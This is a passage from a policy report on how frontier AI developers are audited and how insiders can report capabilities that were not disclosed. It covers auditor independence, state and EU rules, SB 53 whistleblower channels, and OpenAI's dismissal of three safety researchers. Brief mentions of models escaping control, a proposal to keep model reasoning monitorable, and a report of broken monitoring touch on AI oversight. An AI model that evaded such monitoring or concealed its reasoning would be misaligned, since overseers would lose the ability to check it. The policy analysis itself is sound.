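Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

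A common fund would copy the Gujarat reform most closely. Developers would pay a levy, and an outside body would set the fees and choose the auditors. The levy could be affordable. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit with moderate assurance (AAL-2) costs $1 million or more, so yearly audits of five companies would cost at least $5 million. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of $200 million a year on their partnership in embedded evaluation. Developers may find it harder to let an outside body choose who sees their secrets.

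Licensing would let an authority exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has overseen the auditors of listed American companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Gujarat's experience suggests that a licence alone is not enough. Auditors there could already lose their certification for false reports, but that threat does little to deter them if nobody repeats the measurements.

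Liability could make auditors more careful if people harmed by a wrongly cleared model could sue them. It could also make them timid, since a developer might sue over an unfavorable report. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting good-faith auditing only when the auditor follows established best practice, so that careless auditors could still be sued.

Brundage and colleagues also see a role for insurers, because an insurer that must pay for a disaster has its own reasons to want an accurate audit beforehand. They want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit, and the catastrophes that capability thresholds concern could cost far more than any policy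 would pay.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out five conditions for credible assessments inside AI companies, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on their findings. They disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts of interest.
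2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
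4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the fifth condition, while OpenAI's restrictions on contact with its staff fall well short of it.

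Compared with the Gujarat experiment, the list is stronger on access than on incentives. The first condition lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rules out an obvious bribe, but the evaluator still knows that the developer decides on next year's contract. The fourth condition addresses this by requiring secure funding, but does not specify the source. None of the five conditions requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluators, or anyone to repeat their measurements.

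The second condition could partly make up for this. A lenient evaluator would be easier to spot if two organisations examined the same risk and published their differences, but there would be nothing to compare if one covered biology and the other hacking. The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. Their employers carry out such assessments and would benefit from better terms, though experience with this work also helps the signatories know which restrictions get in the way.

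### What the law asks auditors to judge

Legislators can ask an auditor to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, or to check whether the company followed its own procedure for finding out. Most recent rules require something closer to a check of procedure.

| Rule | Status | What the outsider judges |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to companies that sign the code | The model itself, through evaluations |
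| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, including the company's own framework |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Compliance with state law |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nothing about models; it creates a register of auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Whether the company's controls work as intended |

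The European code comes closest to requiring an outside judgement of capability. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the company's own evaluations. The company must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, but it hires them itself and defines the risk tiers used to interpret their results.

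One exception covers new models that count as "similarly safe or safer". Outsiders therefore don't have to retest minor updates, but if the comparison is wrong, a more dangerous model could reach customers without an outside evaluation. Kodama and Chen expected enforcement of the code to begin in August 2026. Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the underlying AI Act.

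Illinois was the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 6 July. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

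The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires a company to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, and then to follow it. The auditor therefore checks whether the company ran the tests it promised but need not judge their quality, so a company can comply by running a weak test if its framework calls for one.

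The auditor could still address a model's capabilities indirectly. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the company's models, so if the company said a model was below a threshold and the auditor found evidence that it was above, that could be a reportable violation. However, the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would probably not cover a company that had sincerely relied on a respectable but inadequate test.

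Illinois has adopted some of the Gujarat reform. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provisions don't require audits to be re-checked. They also don't limit how long a company may keep the same auditor, although Gujarat's old rules did.

The act entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. It does not state whether this includes running tests on the model. The company may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

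John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained in May that he saw nothing in the bill to prohibit "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Senate then amended the bill to require that auditors demonstrate competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Her objection would apply even more strongly to an audit of capabilities, because the auditor would have to interpret the threshold as well as the company's conduct.

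California's governor signed two bills on auditing on 9 September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. An earlier version included a second kind of audit, according to a State Assembly committee's analysis, which assessed models against an "advanced safety standard". An auditor would have to judge a model's capabilities in that audit only if the standard required it. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A register helps a company or regulator find a suitable auditor, but unless the state also checks the auditors' work, it is much the same kind of safeguard that failed in Gujarat.

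Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. The external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Since the controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities during training and deployment, a thorough auditor could check whether the company's tests would detect a dangerous capability. The signatories have not promised that the auditor will measure capabilities independently.

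The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which gives them a large say in what their auditors will check.

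## Setting up channels for insiders to report undisclosed capabilities

Evaluators and auditors can examine only the tests and models they know about. An employee may know about others, and about decisions that an outsider testing the released model may not discover. For example, staff may have left a high score out of the system card or stopped an evaluation once the model began to succeed. The company may have redefined a threshold after seeing the score, or it may be using a stronger, unannounced model internally.

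Suppose a California developer counts a model as below its cyber threshold if the model takes over a simulated network in no more than two of ten attempts. The system card reports two successes. An engineer on the evaluation team has seen the logs of ten later attempts, with better tools, in which the model succeeded six times. The card omits these attempts, and the engineer doesn't know why. There may be a good reason, such as a fault in the simulated network.

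### What California law protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. It used to be of little help here, because hiding a test result broke no specific rule. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, changed that by giving developers new legal duties. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, a large frontier developer must now follow its own published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can report a breach of these duties:

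| What the employee knows | Possible violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The system card omits a high score | A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
| Staff stopped an evaluation early | Failure to follow the framework, if it promised the full test |
| The company redefined a threshold after the score came in | Failure to publish a justification for a material change |
| A stronger model is in use internally | Perhaps none, unless the framework covers internal models or the company's statements are misleading |

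The engineer's case fits the first row. The third row is less useful than it seems, because even a thin justification for moving a company's threshold counts as a published justification.

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger when nobody has broken the law. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the developer's activities must pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This protection applies only to "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's text as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluation engineer probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether other staff do. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include everyone in information security and a narrow one only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

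"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow definition. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The engineer's model attacked the network by itself, but six successes on a simulated network do not show that $1 billion of damage is foreseeable, so the engineer would be safer reporting the misleading system card than the danger.

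Contractors have neither kind of protection, though companies often hire them to probe models for weaknesses. An earlier draft of the law covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. If a contractor had run the same ten attempts and seen the same logs, the company could end the contract without violating either section.

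### A manager, then an anonymous line

The engineer would probably go to a manager first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) data showing that three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisation.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to anyone with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. A manager can check more than any later recipient by reading the logs, asking why the team dropped the second set, and running it again. If the simulated network was faulty, the manager can resolve the report at this stage. However, the manager may be the person who dropped the second set.

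The engineer might also lack legal protection against dismissal. Reporting test results is part of the job, so the company could argue that the conversation was routine work and not whistleblowing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide that AIWI published in July with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), recommends that laws explicitly protect such "duty speech".

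If the manager does nothing, the engineer can report anonymously. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must update the person each month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Monthly updates may be too slow for a release decision. OpenAI reached its final verdict on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after its first warning, so an engineer who reported a concern on the day of the warning might have received no update before the verdict.

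Employees need only good faith to use the line, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the line properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. A detailed report can easily expose its author. If only five people saw the second set of attempts, a report describing them must have come from one of the five, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out which.

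The law also leaves "reasonable" undefined, so a company could have its legal department run the line. But those lawyers owe their duty to the company and would defend it in a dispute with the engineer. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel independent of both the executives and the legal department, preferably one the board controls.

### The board and the evaluators on site

At least once a quarter, the company must share the anonymous reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty does not cover an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. The board can order a new test or delay a release, which makes it the most powerful recipient inside the company. But a report that arrives just after one quarterly update can wait three months for the next, and the company may have released the model by then. Ideally, Ganz and Koch would let employees report directly to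 the board through the internal channel.

Embedded evaluators work in the same building and can read the logs, but neither section of the Labor Code lists them as recipients of reports, so the engineer would need the company's permission to speak to them. Anthropic encourages such conversations, but OpenAI restricts them in ways that would defeat the purpose of a confidential report.

### A regulator in California or Brussels

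The engineer doesn't have to try internal channels first. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, and to "a federal authority". If the engineer reports a misleading system card, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the engineer reports only a danger, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, according to LawAI. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

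Officials would also need help interpreting the logs, so Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving such reports have ready access to technical experts. "Federal authority" is undefined, but it could plausibly include the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, whose staff know how to repeat a cyber evaluation but would still need the company to supply the model voluntarily. LawAI adds that neither California channel is required to guarantee anonymity or confidentiality, so the engineer may have less secrecy when reporting to the government than when using the company's own line.

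In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, this protection began in August 2026. The directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. It also protects whistleblowers' family members, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this omission could deter people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

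The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool before the legal protection began. Ganz and Koch describe it as the world's first AI-specific whistleblowing channel, though Koch advised the office on it. The office can demand a company's documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model itself, so it is better placed than California's attorney general to check the engineer's account. But protection still depends on a suspected breach of the Act, so an engineer who merely disagreed with a well-documented safety decision would have a weaker claim.

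### Legislators and journalists

A member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. But Section 1102.5 covers reports of legal violations to a public body that is conducting an investigation or hearing, so the engineer would be more clearly protected when reporting to a committee that had already opened an inquiry. A committee cannot test a model, but it can question executives in public and demand the missing logs. Committees may soon be more interested in doing so. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and signalled that they would look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

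The press offers insiders the least protection and has the fewest ways to check their claims. A journalist could compare the logs with the system card and ask outside experts whether the logs look authentic, but could not run an unreleased model. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects it when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persists and nobody addresses it. The EU directive contains similar protections. Ganz and Koch do not recommend such protection for American laws because it would have no precedent there.

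### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose instead that the company publishes all its test results. They show that users who bypass the model's refusals can get extremely effective help with a biological weapon, but the company releases the model anyway. LawAI used this case in 2025 to show a gap in California law. The company has not misled anyone, and it may not have broken a promise if its framework leaves the decision to its leadership. Under SB 53, a covered employee could now safely report the danger, but other colleagues could not. If the model gave equally good help with conventional explosives, even the covered employee would probably have no protection, because explosives are not among the three kinds of catastrophic risk.

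Drafters usually propose to protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger, a phrase that American whistleblower law has used for decades:

| Law | Whom it protects | Danger it covers when nobody has broken the law |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk of the three listed kinds |
| Illinois whistleblower law | All employees in the state | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
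| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that this standard suits AI better than California's because courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Employees also don't have to estimate whether a new kind of accident would injure more or fewer than 50 people.

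The last row is the main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It also protects reports of violations of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. But to report a danger, an employee must reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. An engineer who has just discovered the danger could hardly know the second part yet. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the requirement about the company's response, so that the danger alone would be enough.

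Congress has not passed the bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

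Two other proposals are under consideration. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte combined whistleblower protections with independent safety audits. It would also have blocked state laws on model development for three years, which made it more controversial than a bill on whistleblowing alone. In October, Trahan and two colleagues proposed protecting people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

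An insider at a listed company may have some protection under securities law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may apply if the insider's report implicates shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The Act might cover a report that the company told investors a model was below a threshold while hiding the result that put it above, but it might not if the company hid the result only from the public.

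### What retaliation costs each side

AI insiders who report undisclosed capabilities have an unusual amount to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. On those figures, an engineer who forfeited the equity would lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year of work. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country, possibly before a court hears their case.

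The state's fine for retaliating is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes that in every ten and a half minutes or so. The engineer's own lawsuit is the more serious deterrent, and SB 53 makes it easier to win. The engineer must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from reporting.

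Ganz and Koch would go further. They recommend these changes:

- Treat any dismissal, demotion or other punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation by default.
- Set fines as a share of the company's revenue.
- Make the individual managers who retaliate criminally liable.
- Double back pay, and state explicitly that compensation includes lost equity.
- Let foreign whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that their allegations are true.
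- Protect outside evaluators, board members, job applicants and close relatives as well as employees.

The proposals on equity and visas address pressures that are especially strong in AI companies. Criminal liability is harder to justify for borderline cases, because a manager might hesitate to dismiss anyone who had recently filed a report, even for an unrelated reason.

Contracts can also keep insiders silent. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose vested equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. LawAI warned that an early draft of SB 53 might not cover such individual agreements, because it banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing. The final text added "contract", but it protects only the disclosures that the statute lists, so a nondisclosure agreement can still stop an engineer from talking to a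 newspaper.

### What companies promise their staff

Employees not covered by these laws have to rely on company policy. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* reviewed the publicly disclosed channels of seven frontier developers and found wide variation in what staff may report, how far the company protects them from retaliation, and how independent the reviewers are.

Google's code of conduct bans retaliation and covers its extended workforce as well as its employees, so on paper it protects contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. But Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). OpenAI routes reports through its legal team, an arrangement that Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes as a major conflict of interest. The engineer with the missing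 logs has a question more than an accusation, so Anthropic's informal route for asking whether something breaches its scaling policy would suit them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on how they handle reports. Six earned at least some credit for naming an independent recipient, but only two earned any for having independent and well-resourced investigators. Only one earned any credit for giving feedback within three months, and none earned any for acknowledging reports within a week or for allowing an appeal. Some zeros may reflect practices that a company has but does not disclose, though an employee deciding whether to report cannot rely on an unwritten practice.

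In 2025, AIWI found that five of the six companies it was following did not publish their policies at all. It also rates companies on whether they report outcomes. Useful statistics would include the number of reports, how many the company upheld and how long each took. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a company with no reports might have no problems or might have a channel that nobody trusts. Outsiders could begin to distinguish these cases if the company also surveyed its staff on whether they knew about the channel and would use it.

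### Keeping secrets while letting reports through

Employers have a reasonable case for confidentiality. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's model weights or training methods by hiring one of its employees. Developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it.

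Since 2016, federal law has given employees immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity applies to the engineer with the misleading system card. If an engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 might protect them from dismissal, but they might still face a trade-secret claim.

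One option is a designated government office or hotline that can handle sensitive information securely. LawAI suggests that if companies remain worried about leaks, the law could protect only reports to that office. Railway safety has a precedent: federal law directs an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems. But if the designated office were the only protected recipient, an insider would have no other protected route if it lacked experts or came under political pressure to ignore a report. Ganz and Koch prefer several recipients, including the attorney general, federal and state agencies, law enforcement and members of Congress, all able to receive reports confidentially and anonymously.

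Insiders can usually report that a model has crossed a threshold without disclosing many secrets. The engineer could state the model's name, the date, the company's rule and the result (six successes in ten) without revealing how the model works or how it attacked the network. Lawmakers could therefore let insiders report such basic facts to a wide range of recipients, but disclose weights, attack methods and training details only to the secure office.

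Insiders can also check their suspicions before reporting anything. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, they can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a fault in a simulated network is a normal reason to discard ten attempts, and what records a careful team would keep when discarding them. The answers might resolve the concern or give the engineer better grounds for the reasonable belief that the law requires.

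## What insider reports have revealed and how far they can be trusted

There are too few AI cases to estimate how often insiders' reports are right or how many problems they reveal, but corporate fraud has a longer record. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one.

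### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets. After removing weak cases, such as suits that judges had dismissed, they had 216 alleged frauds. They searched the news coverage of each, about 800 articles per case, for whoever had first set events in motion. In 152 cases, that was someone other than the company's own management or board:

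| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

In the study, employees exposed more frauds than any other group, including the auditors and securities regulators whose job was to look for them. The count may understate employees' role, because some journalists may have acted on an employee's secret tip. But the study covers only frauds that became public, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees catch.

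Money made a difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under American law, someone who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In health care, where such cases are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues reported in a 2007 draft that these rewards had not led to more frivolous suits. They found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections for employees had any effect, though their data ended only about two years after the act passed.

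People who exposed fraud often suffered professionally. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Half the auditors who exposed a client's fraud soon lost that client, compared with about 15% of other auditors.

A dangerous capability is harder to report than fraud. An employee who finds invented sales can point to records that contradict the accounts. But experts can honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, METR's three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. If a company published the lowest figure and an employee reported the highest, neither would necessarily be lying. The employee would have a stronger case by reporting that the company had calculated all three figures and published only one.

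Rewards for insiders would also be hard to copy, because hiding a test result leaves no stolen money to recover. If California paid insiders 15% to 30% of its maximum fine under Senate Bill 53, they would receive $150,000 to $300,000. Based on the pay figures in the previous section, an Anthropic engineer could lose about that much in equity for each year of work.

### What AI insiders have disclosed

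An insider at an AI company can disclose facts about a model, facts about how the company tested or guarded it, or opinions about risk. Facts about the model are the most direct evidence of whether it has crossed a capability threshold, but insiders have disclosed few of them.

One possible example is a story that the news site The Information published on 1 September 2026, which claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". He also raised concerns about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Outsiders could not tell which parts of the story were wrong. The story did not reveal a hidden threshold crossing,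 since OpenAI itself declared that day that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Insiders have disclosed more about testing and safeguards. Longterm Wiki mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, received less than a week of safety testing. If that is accurate, the testers had little time to bring out the model's best performance, which is a good reason to trust a low score less. The reports do not show what a longer test would have found.

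Nathan Labenz took part in OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4 and thought the project was too small and poorly run, and the early safety measures ineffective. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that he took his concerns to the board and OpenAI dropped him from the programme. His guest, AIWI founder Karl Koch, said that at least one frontier company's monitoring had been broken for around three to four weeks after a major release. Koch did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

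Some disclosures were about company promises and employee contracts. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that the company had promised the team 20% of its computing power. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

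The letter's complaint about contracts was easy to check, because anyone with a copy of a contract could read its terms, but the letter did not reveal a dangerous model. According to Labenz, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns only after Daniel Kokotajlo and others revealed its agreements that barred criticism of the company.

Many of the best-known insider reports are opinions about risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes an Anthropic colleague as responding, "It's what we've all been saying." In October, David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card, resigned from OpenAI and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, describes Robinson's worries as mundane ones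 about safety culture, not mainly about human extinction.

Insiders are well informed, but their opinions are hard to convert into evidence about a particular model, because even a representative sample would show what staff fear, not whether the model passed a test. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented.

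Anonymous reports are becoming more common. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. That is more than all the named cases AIWI documented over nearly a decade. Anonymity protects insiders but makes it harder to judge what they could have known.

None of the cases described here shows a developer concealing that its model had crossed a capability threshold, though an insider may have reported such a case privately to a board or regulator. The clearest evidence of a dangerous ability in 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's own disclosure and the outside investigation that followed.

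An insider's report can achieve a lot when regulators can examine the product. AIWI describes an insider whose safety reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. Regulators can inspect a car on the road, but they may need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased AI model.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Information's story about Astra also led to the most bitterly disputed case. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and, on 1 October 2026, dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety.

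All three had pressed for more caution. Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning. In August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Balesni discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

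Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Greenblatt also worked on. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Wang was a programme manager who coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety research can catch up. In July, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for such a slowdown.

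In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They say they never received a written explanation, and each describes a different reason:

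| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

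OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

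Balesni called the grounds "pretextual", and Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They set out their case in a four-page letter on 8 October, warning that such dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They also say in the letter that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

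OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, who received it, or whether it found the source of the leak. Its position on Wang is especially unclear because its first statement cited policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but the spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with her access to the email itself. The disappearing messages, which nobody can now read, might have supported either side.

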